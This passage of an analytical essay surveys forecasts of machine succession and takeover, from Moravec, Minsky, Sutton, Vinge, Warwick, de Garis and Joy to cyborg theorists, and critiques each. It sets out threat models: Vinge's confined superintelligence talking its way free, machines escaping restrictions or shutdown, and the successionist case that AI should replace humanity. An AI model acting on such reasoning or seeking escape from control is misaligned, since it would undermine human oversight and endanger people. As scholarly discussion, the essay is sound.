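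In Moravec's scenario, companies move some of their factories and riskier research into space, where robots need no air and there are no rules about pollution or safety. A small "seed colony" can build everything it needs from asteroid ore and sunlight, including copies of itself. Humanity's end begins when a parent company fails and leaves its research division unsupervised, which results in what he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

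The abandoned machines compete for matter and energy. They rarely go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Intelligence is the greatest advantage, so they shrink their parts and build better brains, until a glowing region of machine thought expands towards Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". According to *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a profile on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, he extended the process in his book *Robot* (1999) until everything had become part of a growing sphere of pure computation.

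Moravec gave Platt no date for anything after 2040. His robots can be late, but the succession itself cannot.

The safeguards Moravec listed for Platt deal with cheating and excessive size, and neither would stop the wildlife. A law could require companies to shut down their space operations before they folded. Moravec could reply that a single lapse would be enough, and that somebody would eventually slip up. Even so, people disappear in his scenario because the work he considered most important has failed, and it is hard to see why they should welcome that.

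### The argument from children

Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing people because he saw the machines as humanity's "mind children", the phrase he used as the title of his 1988 book. Robots would at first learn everything they knew from people and imitate human goals and methods, which would make them humanity's cultural descendants. "The robots will be a continuation of us," he told Platt. He reasoned that parents do not usually mourn when their children surpass them, and that a takeover by machines would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation makes the previous one extinct.

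He had held this view for years. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which he looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" as descendants. He was blunter in *Mind Children*, where he described a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*).

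He also argued that humanity could not last in its present form, because a comet, an incurable disease or an unstable sun would eventually destroy it, while beings that had changed themselves radically could survive. This is a reason to want some hardier descendants, but it does not show that they must replace biological people, since a civilisation with robots on the asteroids would presumably be better at deflecting comets.

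The machines might inherit human values at first, while people were still programming them. But once they were competing in space, a human value would survive only if it helped them compete or hardly hindered them. Moravec told Platt that the machines would be curious about humans as part of their own past, much as people are curious about how life began. But people's interest in the first cells does not lead them to put the welfare of bacteria first. He also thought the machines could recreate human civilisation in a simulation with few resources, using data compression to remove whatever "isn't important". They would then not need to keep the original humans alive to satisfy their curiosity.

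Moravec's scenario differs from parenthood in three ways. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but in his scenario people die because superior machines want to use the planet. Parents also leave human children behind. And most people would have had no part in building the machines, so they would be making way for somebody else's children.

When Platt asked about people who did not want this future, Moravec said, "they'll get used to it!" He then said that he only wanted to give people a choice. They could buy a housecleaning robot or not, then upgrade to one that learned, and later to one that claimed to be conscious. But someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to humanity's replacement, and people who never buy one will face the same takeover. Moravec had also just told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", and that people like him were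 mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. If so, the purchases hardly matter. His remarks do not answer one of the questions in Gwern's list, which is whether people have the right to create a species that will inevitably dispose of them.

Moravec expected robots to describe their own workings in psychological terms. A robot might say it disliked bumping into things, meaning that collisions produced a negative signal inside it. He asked how anyone could prove that a machine that seemed conscious, and claimed to be, was not. Perhaps nobody could. But machines without experience could not enjoy the Earth they inherited, and Moravec was asking people to risk everything without addressing whether their successors would be conscious. He wanted the future to hold "far more interesting stories" than the human ones, but those stories would have little value if nobody could experience them.

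Some of Moravec's contemporaries were appalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed it in *Matter Over Mind* (The New York Review, 1990) and, by Platt's count, twice called its ideas "horrific". Geraci and Robinson, who study religion and science, describe an argument that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their claims from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Moravec himself told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. The resemblance may explain why these claims appeal to people, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

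### Minsky's children

A year before the *Wired* interview, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, had reached a conclusion that sounds much like Moravec's. Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children." His argument began with the ordinary wish to be healthy and wise. People would first replace worn-out body parts, then find ways to augment their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely using nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules. According to the *Scientific American* abstract, people freed from biology could choose how long to live, including forever.

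Minsky's robots would include people who had gradually rebuilt themselves, so a reader could hope to become one, and nobody would have to be pushed aside. But this depends on the claim that a person survives the replacement of their brain, which Moravec tried to defend with his thought experiment about a robot surgeon. If that claim is false, Minsky's voluntary route would also end with machines and no people.

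Minsky also imagined mind children that thought a million times faster than people, according to organism.earth's summary of the article. At that speed, a machine would do a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds and a human lifetime's worth in about 45 minutes. Parents who kept their original brains would find it hard to talk with such a child or raise it.

### Who defends succession now

By 2026 journalists were calling people who agreed with Moravec "successionists". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of them as people who regard artificial intelligence as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to hold the machines back, even if humanity goes extinct. Torres, a critic of the whole movement, objects that the label hides a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley also want posthumans to replace the biological species, but insist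 that the posthumans be altered versions of themselves. That group would include Minsky's self-rebuilders but not Moravec's wildlife.

The most eminent successionist is probably Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards by trial and error. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying in 2023 that "we should not resist succession". In an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. He saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", and said that if people were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be, their disappearance would be OK.

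Most parents would refuse the button, but they restrain their children in other ways, and the law restrains them once the children grow up. A child also cannot overpower everyone else on Earth. Sutton's last remark depends on an uncertain condition, and he did not say who would decide whether it had been met.

Sutton's research also fits awkwardly with the comparison of machines to children. Moravec called robots our children because they would learn everything from us. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, however, Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

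According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Google co-founder Larry Page has argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He has also reportedly called attempts to protect humanity from it "speciesist". Daniel Faggella goes further, arguing that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, according to Shapiro (2026) in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Shapiro used to agree with Faggella but no longer does.

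Elon Musk is harder to classify. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, but he did not say what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. Wright describes him as a staunch believer in human-machine merger. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reported that Musk had said in July that humans would not be in charge of the world in ten years, but this forecast does not imply that he approved of the outcome.

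Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told the *Journal*'s essayist that few people believe humanity should get out of the way, but that those who do occupy "stations of great influence". Many more people seem resigned to losing control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and he was more afraid that everybody would die. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes plans to let AI systems take charge, but he knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligent machines.

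Under such a handover people would still be alive, and perhaps very comfortable, much as in Moravec's decades of universal retirement, which he expected to end.

### Moravec in 2026

Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks a few years after *Robot* because he was tired of travelling to persuade people. In April 2026, aged 77, he let a reporter visit him at home in Pennsylvania. The Chinese profile retells what appears to be the resulting interview in *New York* magazine, so his remarks here come through translation. He thought AI was developing broadly as he had predicted and would not take much longer. His latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

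Moravec admitted one serious mistake, which was expecting engineers to write advanced machine minds in modules and decide every detail of the machines' goals. Engineers instead train neural networks on data, and the networks develop an internal structure that nobody wrote. Moravec had not taken neural networks seriously, and their success astonished him. He said people would have to make way for the machines in any case. Networks already got around restrictions, which suggested to him that attempts to control them would not work very well.

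This damages his own case more than he seemed to notice. He had told Platt that everything depended on how people crafted the machines and their laws. If people cannot write the machines' motives, they cannot meet that condition for a good outcome. In his favor, networks that learn from human writing absorb far more human culture than his washing-machine robots would have, but a machine can learn what people value without sharing those values.

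Moravec also recalled a debate with Weizenbaum in Germany, before an audience that sided with Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had said that they were basically discussing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever, and according to 虎嗅网 he has not taken back his ideas. The point about species is a poor reply, because murder is wrong even though everyone dies eventually. It also leaves out the comforting part of the argument from children, in which humanity continues through its heirs.

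Moravec said he no longer wanted to upload his mind, which sounded uncomfortable and a bit painful. Even in the 1990s he had not expected to live long enough to do it. In 1989 he had dreaded a long life spent watching cleverer machines and listening to their baby-talk. Now he spent much of the day chatting with ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship designs. He told the reporter he was a spectator, and that it felt wonderful to see AI advance without having to do any of the work.

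## The view that machines would endanger humanity

Moravec did not mind the prospect of machines replacing people. Other writers accepted much of his forecast but were alarmed by it, for different reasons. Vinge feared minds that could outthink people and would not be anyone's tools. Warwick feared that machines would come to dominate people as people dominate animals. Hugo de Garis, who led a team trying to build artificial brains in Kyoto, expected people to fight one another over whether to build superior machines. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, most feared individuals with access to self-replicating technologies.

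A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about another. A machine that always obeyed its owner would remove much of Warwick's worry, but it would not address Joy's worry that an owner might use it to start a plague.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge assumed that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, and thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. At a workshop in August 1992, researchers generally agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than was generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

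Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never happen if this minority was right, and he was clearer than most forecasters of the period about what would count against his prediction. He wrote that people would then see hardware improvements begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

Vernor Vinge thought a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The comparison gives a reason to doubt that a more intelligent being would serve a less intelligent one by default. But it leaves out that people would design the machine, and they might build one that wanted to serve them.

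Vinge's next premise was that competition makes it impossible to stop development. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one lets somebody else get it first. Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". But governments would have much less reason to race if they all believed that the winner would lose everything too. The premise holds only if at least some of them doubt the danger, or think that they alone can control the machine. That is quite likely, but it is a weaker claim than the one Vinge made.

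The engineer Eric Drexler, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, also expected superhuman intelligences and saw them as a threat to the existing order. By Vinge's account, Drexler thought people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers and safely examine and use their results. Vinge considered physical confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters. Over a few years, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free.

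Speed gives a confined machine more time to plan but no more information. If its keepers take ten seconds to answer a question, the wait is equivalent to almost four months at the machine's speed of thought. They can also refuse any advice they do not understand. Drexler's plan could work for as long as people acted only on results they could check. The two men's disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would be that patient, since the most valuable results might be the hardest to check and an impatient rival might not bother.

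Vinge called the prisoner, a human-like mind running at high speed, "weakly superhuman". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would be a harder case because it would differ in kind. A dog's mind would probably never arrive at a human insight, even if it ran very fast for a thousand years. Likewise, people may be unable to anticipate what a strongly superhuman mind would try.

The other safeguard was to build rules into the machine itself, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws against robots harming people. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. His objection therefore depends on competition and on the size of the loss in ability, which he did not estimate. If the loss were small, a cautious builder could still compete. He nevertheless found the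 idea attractive, and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free.

Vinge concluded from these premises that the human era would end, meaning that people would no longer be in charge of events. This could happen without anyone dying. Physical extinction was one possibility, but he thought it might not be the scariest. A world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, which might be the closest thing left to humanity. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

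Vernor Vinge hoped that powerful minds might follow a rule he remembered from I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it was hard to say what a powerful being would gain by being kind.

Vinge thought people could still set initial conditions that would make the outcome less hostile. A small action could have a large effect, as when starting an avalanche, but it might not be clear which action was the right one. If competition is as strong as he believed, people will not keep up measures that put them at a disadvantage. This may be why he spent so much of his essay on intelligence amplification, since many of those projects would pay for themselves.

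### Warwick and the off-switch

In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people rule the Earth only because they are more intelligent than anything else on it, since many animals are stronger or faster. He joked that if a baby were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, people could drown it in the Thames. He thought machines would be a more serious rival because they would be different from people and have advantages that people lack.

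In the book, Warwick mostly treated intelligence as the power to dominate. That makes it true by definition that a more intelligent machine would dominate people. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, as most readers would assume, he still has to show how a machine that solves problems better would end up in charge.

Warwick thought that an intelligent network with no physical means of acting could do no more than run the banks, the stock exchange and trade. But he warned that a government might connect one to missiles and pilotless planes and let it respond to an attack without waiting for a person. Such a system might decide to attack first, especially if the enemy had one too. In his view, the side with the more intelligent system would win, and people would be "the pawns".

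Warwick expected readers to object that people could always turn the machine off. He replied that turning off a defence system would leave its owners exposed, and that nobody could turn off the Internet because it was too big and people depended on it too much. This is the best part of his case because people may hand over control for ordinary reasons, and then fear one another too much to take it back, even if machines have no ambitions.

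He then predicted slavery, human farms and perhaps human pets, but these predictions don't follow from the argument about weapons. People farm animals for meat and wool. Machines that were better than people at every kind of work would have little use for human slaves, so they seem more likely to neglect people than to farm them.

Warwick's evidence came from a group of small wheeled robots at Reading that he called the seven dwarves. According to Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), one of them learned to move around a pen and then, over the Internet, trained a robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same. Warwick called this "a fairly simple demonstration" that robots learn and do not just follow a program. It was an early example of the skill-sharing Moravec expected, but a robot's learning to avoid walls is little evidence of whether a more intelligent robot would seek power.

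Warwick's dates varied. He told Salon that computer brains would roughly match human ones in 20 to 30 years, or between 2019 and 2029. The Independent reported a more cautious forecast, in which a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. According to a bookseller's description of his *March of the Machines*, robots might reach human intelligence in ten years, or by about 2007. They did not, and the vaguest prediction, about a machine takeover, cannot be proved wrong for decades.

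The same description includes Warwick's call for an urgent treaty against the proliferation of such machines, which seems at odds with his own work. He told Salon that people "would be crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates, then explained his experiments in machine intelligence. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reported that he won over an Edinburgh audience on medical implants but found it harder to persuade people that computers would soon take over the world.

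### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis called a machine of this kind an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) expected researchers to be able to build one within one or two human generations. He compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom had thought hard about the consequences of splitting the uranium atom. He added that an atomic bomb at least had the advantage of being "totally stupid", so people stayed in control of it.

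De Garis accepted that engineers would build fairly intelligent machines that obeyed orders, but he worried about machines that could redesign themselves. A machine needs a standard to judge whether a change is an improvement, and it would have none for changes to the structures at the top of its design. Biology has the same problem, and its only test is survival. De Garis thought artilects might have to rely on that test too, in which case the next experiment could eliminate any sympathy they had for people. During a shortage of materials, they might remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species, with no more qualms than people have about killing mosquitoes or cattle.

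De Garis's argument assumes that a machine would be willing to experiment with its most basic aims. A machine that cared about people would have good reason not to make a change that it foresaw would stop it from caring. The argument is stronger for machines that alter themselves at random, as he imagined, than for machines that choose their changes carefully.

De Garis argued that the uncertainty was enough to start a war, whether or not the machines ever turned hostile. In 1989 he thought it unlikely that any world government could enforce a ban within 20 to 50 years, because each military power would fear that the other side was building smarter "soldier robots". Even if a ban held, people would argue over whether to keep it forever. Some would see building artilects as humanity's duty and stopping them as a crime on a cosmic scale. He called these people Cosmists, and he called their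 opponents Terras, later Terrans, because they wanted humanity to remain dominant on Earth.

Hugo de Garis considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines and "suffer the consequences", but the artilects might come back. The programmer Hal Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that this closely resembled Moravec's picture of machines developing in space while Earth was left in peace for a time.

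In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis predicted that the Terrans would eventually try to exterminate the Cosmists to save the species, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. About 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century, and he thought twenty-first-century weapons would raise the toll to billions. He later added a third camp, the Cyborgs, who would try to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

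De Garis's death toll is guesswork. He scaled up the total from a century of wars, purges and genocides and applied it to a single dispute that has not begun. People have also argued bitterly over nuclear power and modified crops without going to war over them. But his forecast has one advantage over the others, in that it could come true even if thinking machines were not hostile, or could never be built, so long as enough armed people believed they were coming.

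De Garis headed a "Brain Builder Group" at Utah State University when he released a second version of his book *The Artilect War* (2001). He expected billions of deaths but kept working on artificial brains, which is a small piece of evidence for Vinge's view that fear alone will not stop this research.

### Joy and self-replication

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traces Joy's unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard Kurzweil tell Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, which quoted a passage on how people might drift into depending on machines. Joy saw some merit in the passage and was disturbed to learn that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly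 injured a friend of Joy's.

Moravec's book *Robot* also alarmed Joy. Moravec had compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in better competitors from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy took no comfort from the idea that the robots would be humanity's heirs, because he thought they "would in no sense be our children".

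Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he grouped together because their products might copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, "but one bot can become many". If a bot and all its copies each copied themselves once an hour, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require none of these. He thought this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would enable individuals and small groups to kill on a huge scale.

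Joy feared that someone might engineer a plague, by accident or on purpose. He also repeated Drexler's warning that tiny artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, which people in the field called the gray goo problem. He thought the breakthrough that would make such devices possible was likely within 20 years. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, a doubling every 18 months, and thought intelligent robots might follow. He saw only "a small step" from intelligent robots to a species of robots that copied themselves.

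Joy's warning is most convincing about disease. A virus already copies itself, so someone who knew how to alter one might need little more than that knowledge. A self-copying robot would also require metal, power and a way to make computer chips, which are harder for an individual to obtain. The warning is only partly about machine intelligence, since neither a plague nor gray goo has to be intelligent.

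### Giving up research

Joy considered two alternatives before settling on his proposal. The first was to leave Earth, but most people would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The second was to build defences. Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the living world, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that this system might attack the living world itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

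Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, his term for restricting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and would need the courage to report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance, because companies would lose secrets and individuals would lose privacy.

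Vinge's argument about competition implied that such a ban would fail, and Moravec told Joy much the same in person in 2000. Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because they needed no special materials and people could develop them on a small scale. Even a slightly better process lets one company grow at another's expense. He recalled that in the late 1980s, when Japanese competition was fierce, American industry had a slogan that a company must "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

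Joy's premise makes his remedy harder to carry out. If knowledge alone can cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to find every person who has it. Joy recognized this, and wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and cannot be put back in a box. People would therefore have to hold back before anyone makes the discovery, when they know least about what they are giving up.

Joy's best precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. As he told it, the government realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer not creating them. This is a counterexample to Vinge's claim that competition always wins, and the same reasoning could apply to other technologies that are hard to invent and easy to copy. It is a less useful guide to robotics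 or genetic engineering, because biological weapons had no large commercial market. Joy acknowledged that the technologies he feared did not divide neatly into military and commercial uses.

### The Stanford symposium

Joy met his critics at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, at a symposium where Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had asked the speakers whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, one of the speakers, later recalled in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that "The question was serious", although it was April Fools' Day. Books published by Kurzweil and Moravec the year before had prompted the symposium, according to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) put the crowd at 700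 to 800.

An attendee, csy, noted in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* that Hofstadter had invited no serious sceptics about machine intelligence. The speakers disagreed about when intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous they would be, but their broad agreement that such machines were possible reflects who was invited.

Moravec answered Joy with an analogy from biology. The first organisms that copied themselves presumably had no immune systems, and developed such defences only after other organisms began to eat them. He thought societies respond to new weapons in a similar way. The recipe for dynamite has spread everywhere, and anyone can make a fertiliser bomb, yet attacks remain isolated because societies have developed ways to counter them. An engineered disease might do considerable damage if someone released it, but the world would then mobilise a thousand times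 as many people to fight it as had worked on creating it.

This analogy is flawed because immune systems evolved through the deaths of organisms that lacked them, while others survived to breed. There is only one human civilisation, so it must survive the first attack to learn from it. Dynamite is also a poor comparison, since the recipe spreads but each stick explodes only once. Moravec pointed out that diseases tend to become milder over time because killing hosts does not benefit a pathogen, though he admitted that new diseases can be extremely deadly. An attacker could release a designed disease while it was still deadly. As a last resort, Moravec suggested that people could escape biological threats by ceasing to be biological, which would be little help to anyone who wanted to stay human.

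Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, wanted more research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders before anyone gave it up. According to csy, Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle replied, "I'm not sure." Joy had a point, since biological weapons had existed for decades and the question was still open. Another attendee, commenting on csy's account, recalled that Joy asked the audience the same question about nanotechnology. About half thought it would favour attack, and a third defence. When Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two thirds raised their hands.

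Merkle also described a safer design, in which tiny replicating machines would receive their instructions by broadcast instead of carrying a full set inside them. They could not keep copying themselves without the signal. This is a sensible protection against accidents, but a malicious person could broadcast harmful instructions or build a different machine.

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software because of the possible harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. According to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded less than half an hour later that unrestrained development of everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

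### How societies respond

Two weeks later, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid made a broader objection in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that Joy saw a technology coming but overlooked the people who might slow it down. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a small nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but by 2000 its makers were struggling with boycotts.

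Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They were right that Joy had taken a very large step in going from a small protein fragment that copies itself to a species of robots. Their reassurance that robots could not learn "in any significant way" was less convincing, because it described the machines of 2000 and gave no reason why later ones should have the same limits.

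The history of opposition to nuclear power supports Joy in one respect. That opposition grew partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were terrible but limited, whereas Joy worried about accidents that would leave nobody to protest afterwards. Reactors are also large and easy to find, so neighbours can object to them, but people cannot protest against a laboratory they do not know about.

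Raj Reddy, founder of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked, also based his prediction on human choices. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he predicted that none of the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human capabilities. Companies have since spent far more than that on machine intelligence, so his reason was wrong, although some of the forecasts remain unresolved.

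Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy for the warning. Thomas Malthus had predicted that a growing population would starve, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both men had helped to prevent those futures by alarming people into action, and that Joy might do the same. If so, his proposal to give up some research is one of the social responses they said he had overlooked. The possibility that his warning works also makes his forecast harder to judge than a predicted date for a housecleaning robot, because if the disaster never happens, he may have been wrong about the danger or enough people may have listened.

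## The view that people and machines were already joined

Joy worried about what might happen within a few decades. Other writers of the period thought the important change had already happened, because people and machines were so intertwined that it was misleading to treat them as separate. Since these writers were describing their own time, their claims have to be judged on the evidence each offered.

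The writers often treated three claims as one: that some tools are literally part of their user's mind, that people cannot manage without machines, and that machines cannot manage without people. The examples of a pacemaker, a notebook and a power grid help to distinguish them.

| | Is it part of someone's mind? | Can people manage without it? | Can it manage without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | No. It regulates the heartbeat and does no thinking. | Some patients can't. Everyone else can. | No. Surgeons have to fit it and replace it when the battery runs down. |
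| Notebook | Possibly, for someone with a failing memory who consults it all day. | Most people can. The person with the failing memory would struggle. | It will survive in a drawer, but it is useless until someone writes in it. |
| Power grid | No. | A modern city can't for long. | No. Engineers have to run and repair it. |

A device can be implanted and indispensable without being part of a mind. A pacemaker sits inside the body, and its owner may die without it, but nobody thinks it believes or remembers anything. People and the power grid depend on each other, since a city needs the grid and the grid needs its crews. The fig tree and the insect in Licklider's example depend on each other in the same way.

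### Haraway's cyborgs

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway published her "Manifesto for Cyborgs" in *Socialist Review* in 1985. *A Cyborg Manifesto*, the version in her book of essays (Haraway, 1991), defines a cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism, found in social reality as well as in fiction. She wrote that by the late twentieth century "we are cyborgs".

She took her evidence from modern medicine, production and war. Medicine was full of couplings between bodies and machines. Production made Taylorism, the practice of timing and directing a worker's every motion, seem idyllic. War depended on what the Pentagon called C3I (command, control, communication and intelligence), an $84 billion item in the 1984 US defence budget.

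Haraway also argued that three old boundaries had broken down. Language and tool use no longer convincingly separated people from animals. Older machines could not move or design themselves, but newer ones blurred the difference between things that develop on their own and things that somebody designs. "Our machines are disturbingly lively," she wrote, "and we ourselves frighteningly inert." The line between the physical and the non-physical had also become vague, because the best machines were tiny, portable and made of little more than signals.

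Her examples don't show that everyone is a cyborg. Patients with implants are cyborgs in the literal sense, but most people in 1985 had no implant. Factory workers and soldiers on command networks depend on machines to do their jobs, which is a weaker connection.

This would probably not have troubled Haraway, who said she was building "an ironic political myth". She wanted to persuade socialists and feminists to stop appealing to a lost natural wholeness, and a cyborg has no such past to return to. She admitted that cyborgs were the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, but added that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. Counting pacemakers could not refute a myth like this, nor could a later rise in the number of implants confirm it.

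### Poster and Turkle

Mark Poster used a much looser standard. He thought people were already moving towards a cyborg identity simply by relying on machines, which would also have been true of people who relied on mills and ploughs. He used a stricter standard in *The Second Media Age* (1995), in a passage about the Internet that Elon University reproduces. He wrote that people felt fear and hostility towards machines and only dimly recognised that they had become interdependent with them. A successful interface would therefore have to seem not to be there, drawing the person in and producing a cyborg in the sense of "one meshing with machines".

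In the 1994 interview at Elon University, Poster said the trend affected social groups differently but seemed to be reaching the whole human race. He preferred to ask how people could respond "in optimal ways" rather than whether the trend was good or bad, because he thought the second question only produced nostalgia. But choosing the best response requires some view of what is good or bad about the trend, and a person can dislike a change without wanting to go back.

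Poster's practical advice holds despite this objection. In another part of the interview at Elon University, he urged people to include machines in their political positions. He said that if nobody tried, or everyone who tried failed, corporations and nation states would shape the Internet to suit themselves. He was not hopeful, and thought even suggesting a political response risked drawing laughter.

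Sherry Turkle drew her evidence from how people talked about computers and behaved around them. In a passage from *Life on the Screen* held at Elon University, she reported that people had become comfortable describing computers in psychological terms and granting them a certain intelligence, so the argument over what separated people from machines had moved to whether a machine could be alive. The same people might treat a computer as sentient in one setting and insist in another that it was nothing like them.

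These observations are about attitudes, which are a poor guide to how much people depend on machines. Everyone in a city relies on the power grid, but hardly anyone thinks it is alive. A child may be sure that a toy is alive and forget about it within a week. Turkle was more careful than Haraway or Poster, because she asked to what extent people had become cyborgs and left the question open.

### De Landa's insects

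Manuel De Landa was more interested in how machines depended on people. *Prolegomena to a Future Robot History* (Vaccari and Barnet, 2009) describes how he imagined a future robot historian tracing its own ancestry. This historian would care little about great inventors or generals, and would see people as the insects that pollinated machines while the machines had no reproductive organs of their own.

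De Landa based part of his case on a history of logic. People first solved problems by habit and rule of thumb. Logicians then turned some of these methods into formal rules, which engineers later built into switches and circuits. De Landa said that logical structures had "migrated" from the human body to the machine.

De Landa took the rest of his evidence from war. *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1992), a review of the book in Voice Literary Supplement, mentions Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, and the American military's support for the young computer industry. According to *Manuel DeLanda*, which outlines his second chapter, he also argued that military discipline always tries to eliminate the soldier's judgment. He thought "predatory machines", which would hunt people without human control, were the latest stage in this process. The reviewer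 was reminded of Gulf War television pictures in which a smart bomb seemed to know exactly where it was going.

De Landa even doubted that people had invented machines. He told Wired that a hurricane assembles itself and is literally a motor, because it draws heat from a reservoir and runs it through a cycle. But this example shows only that a simple heat engine can form without people, which no computer has done.

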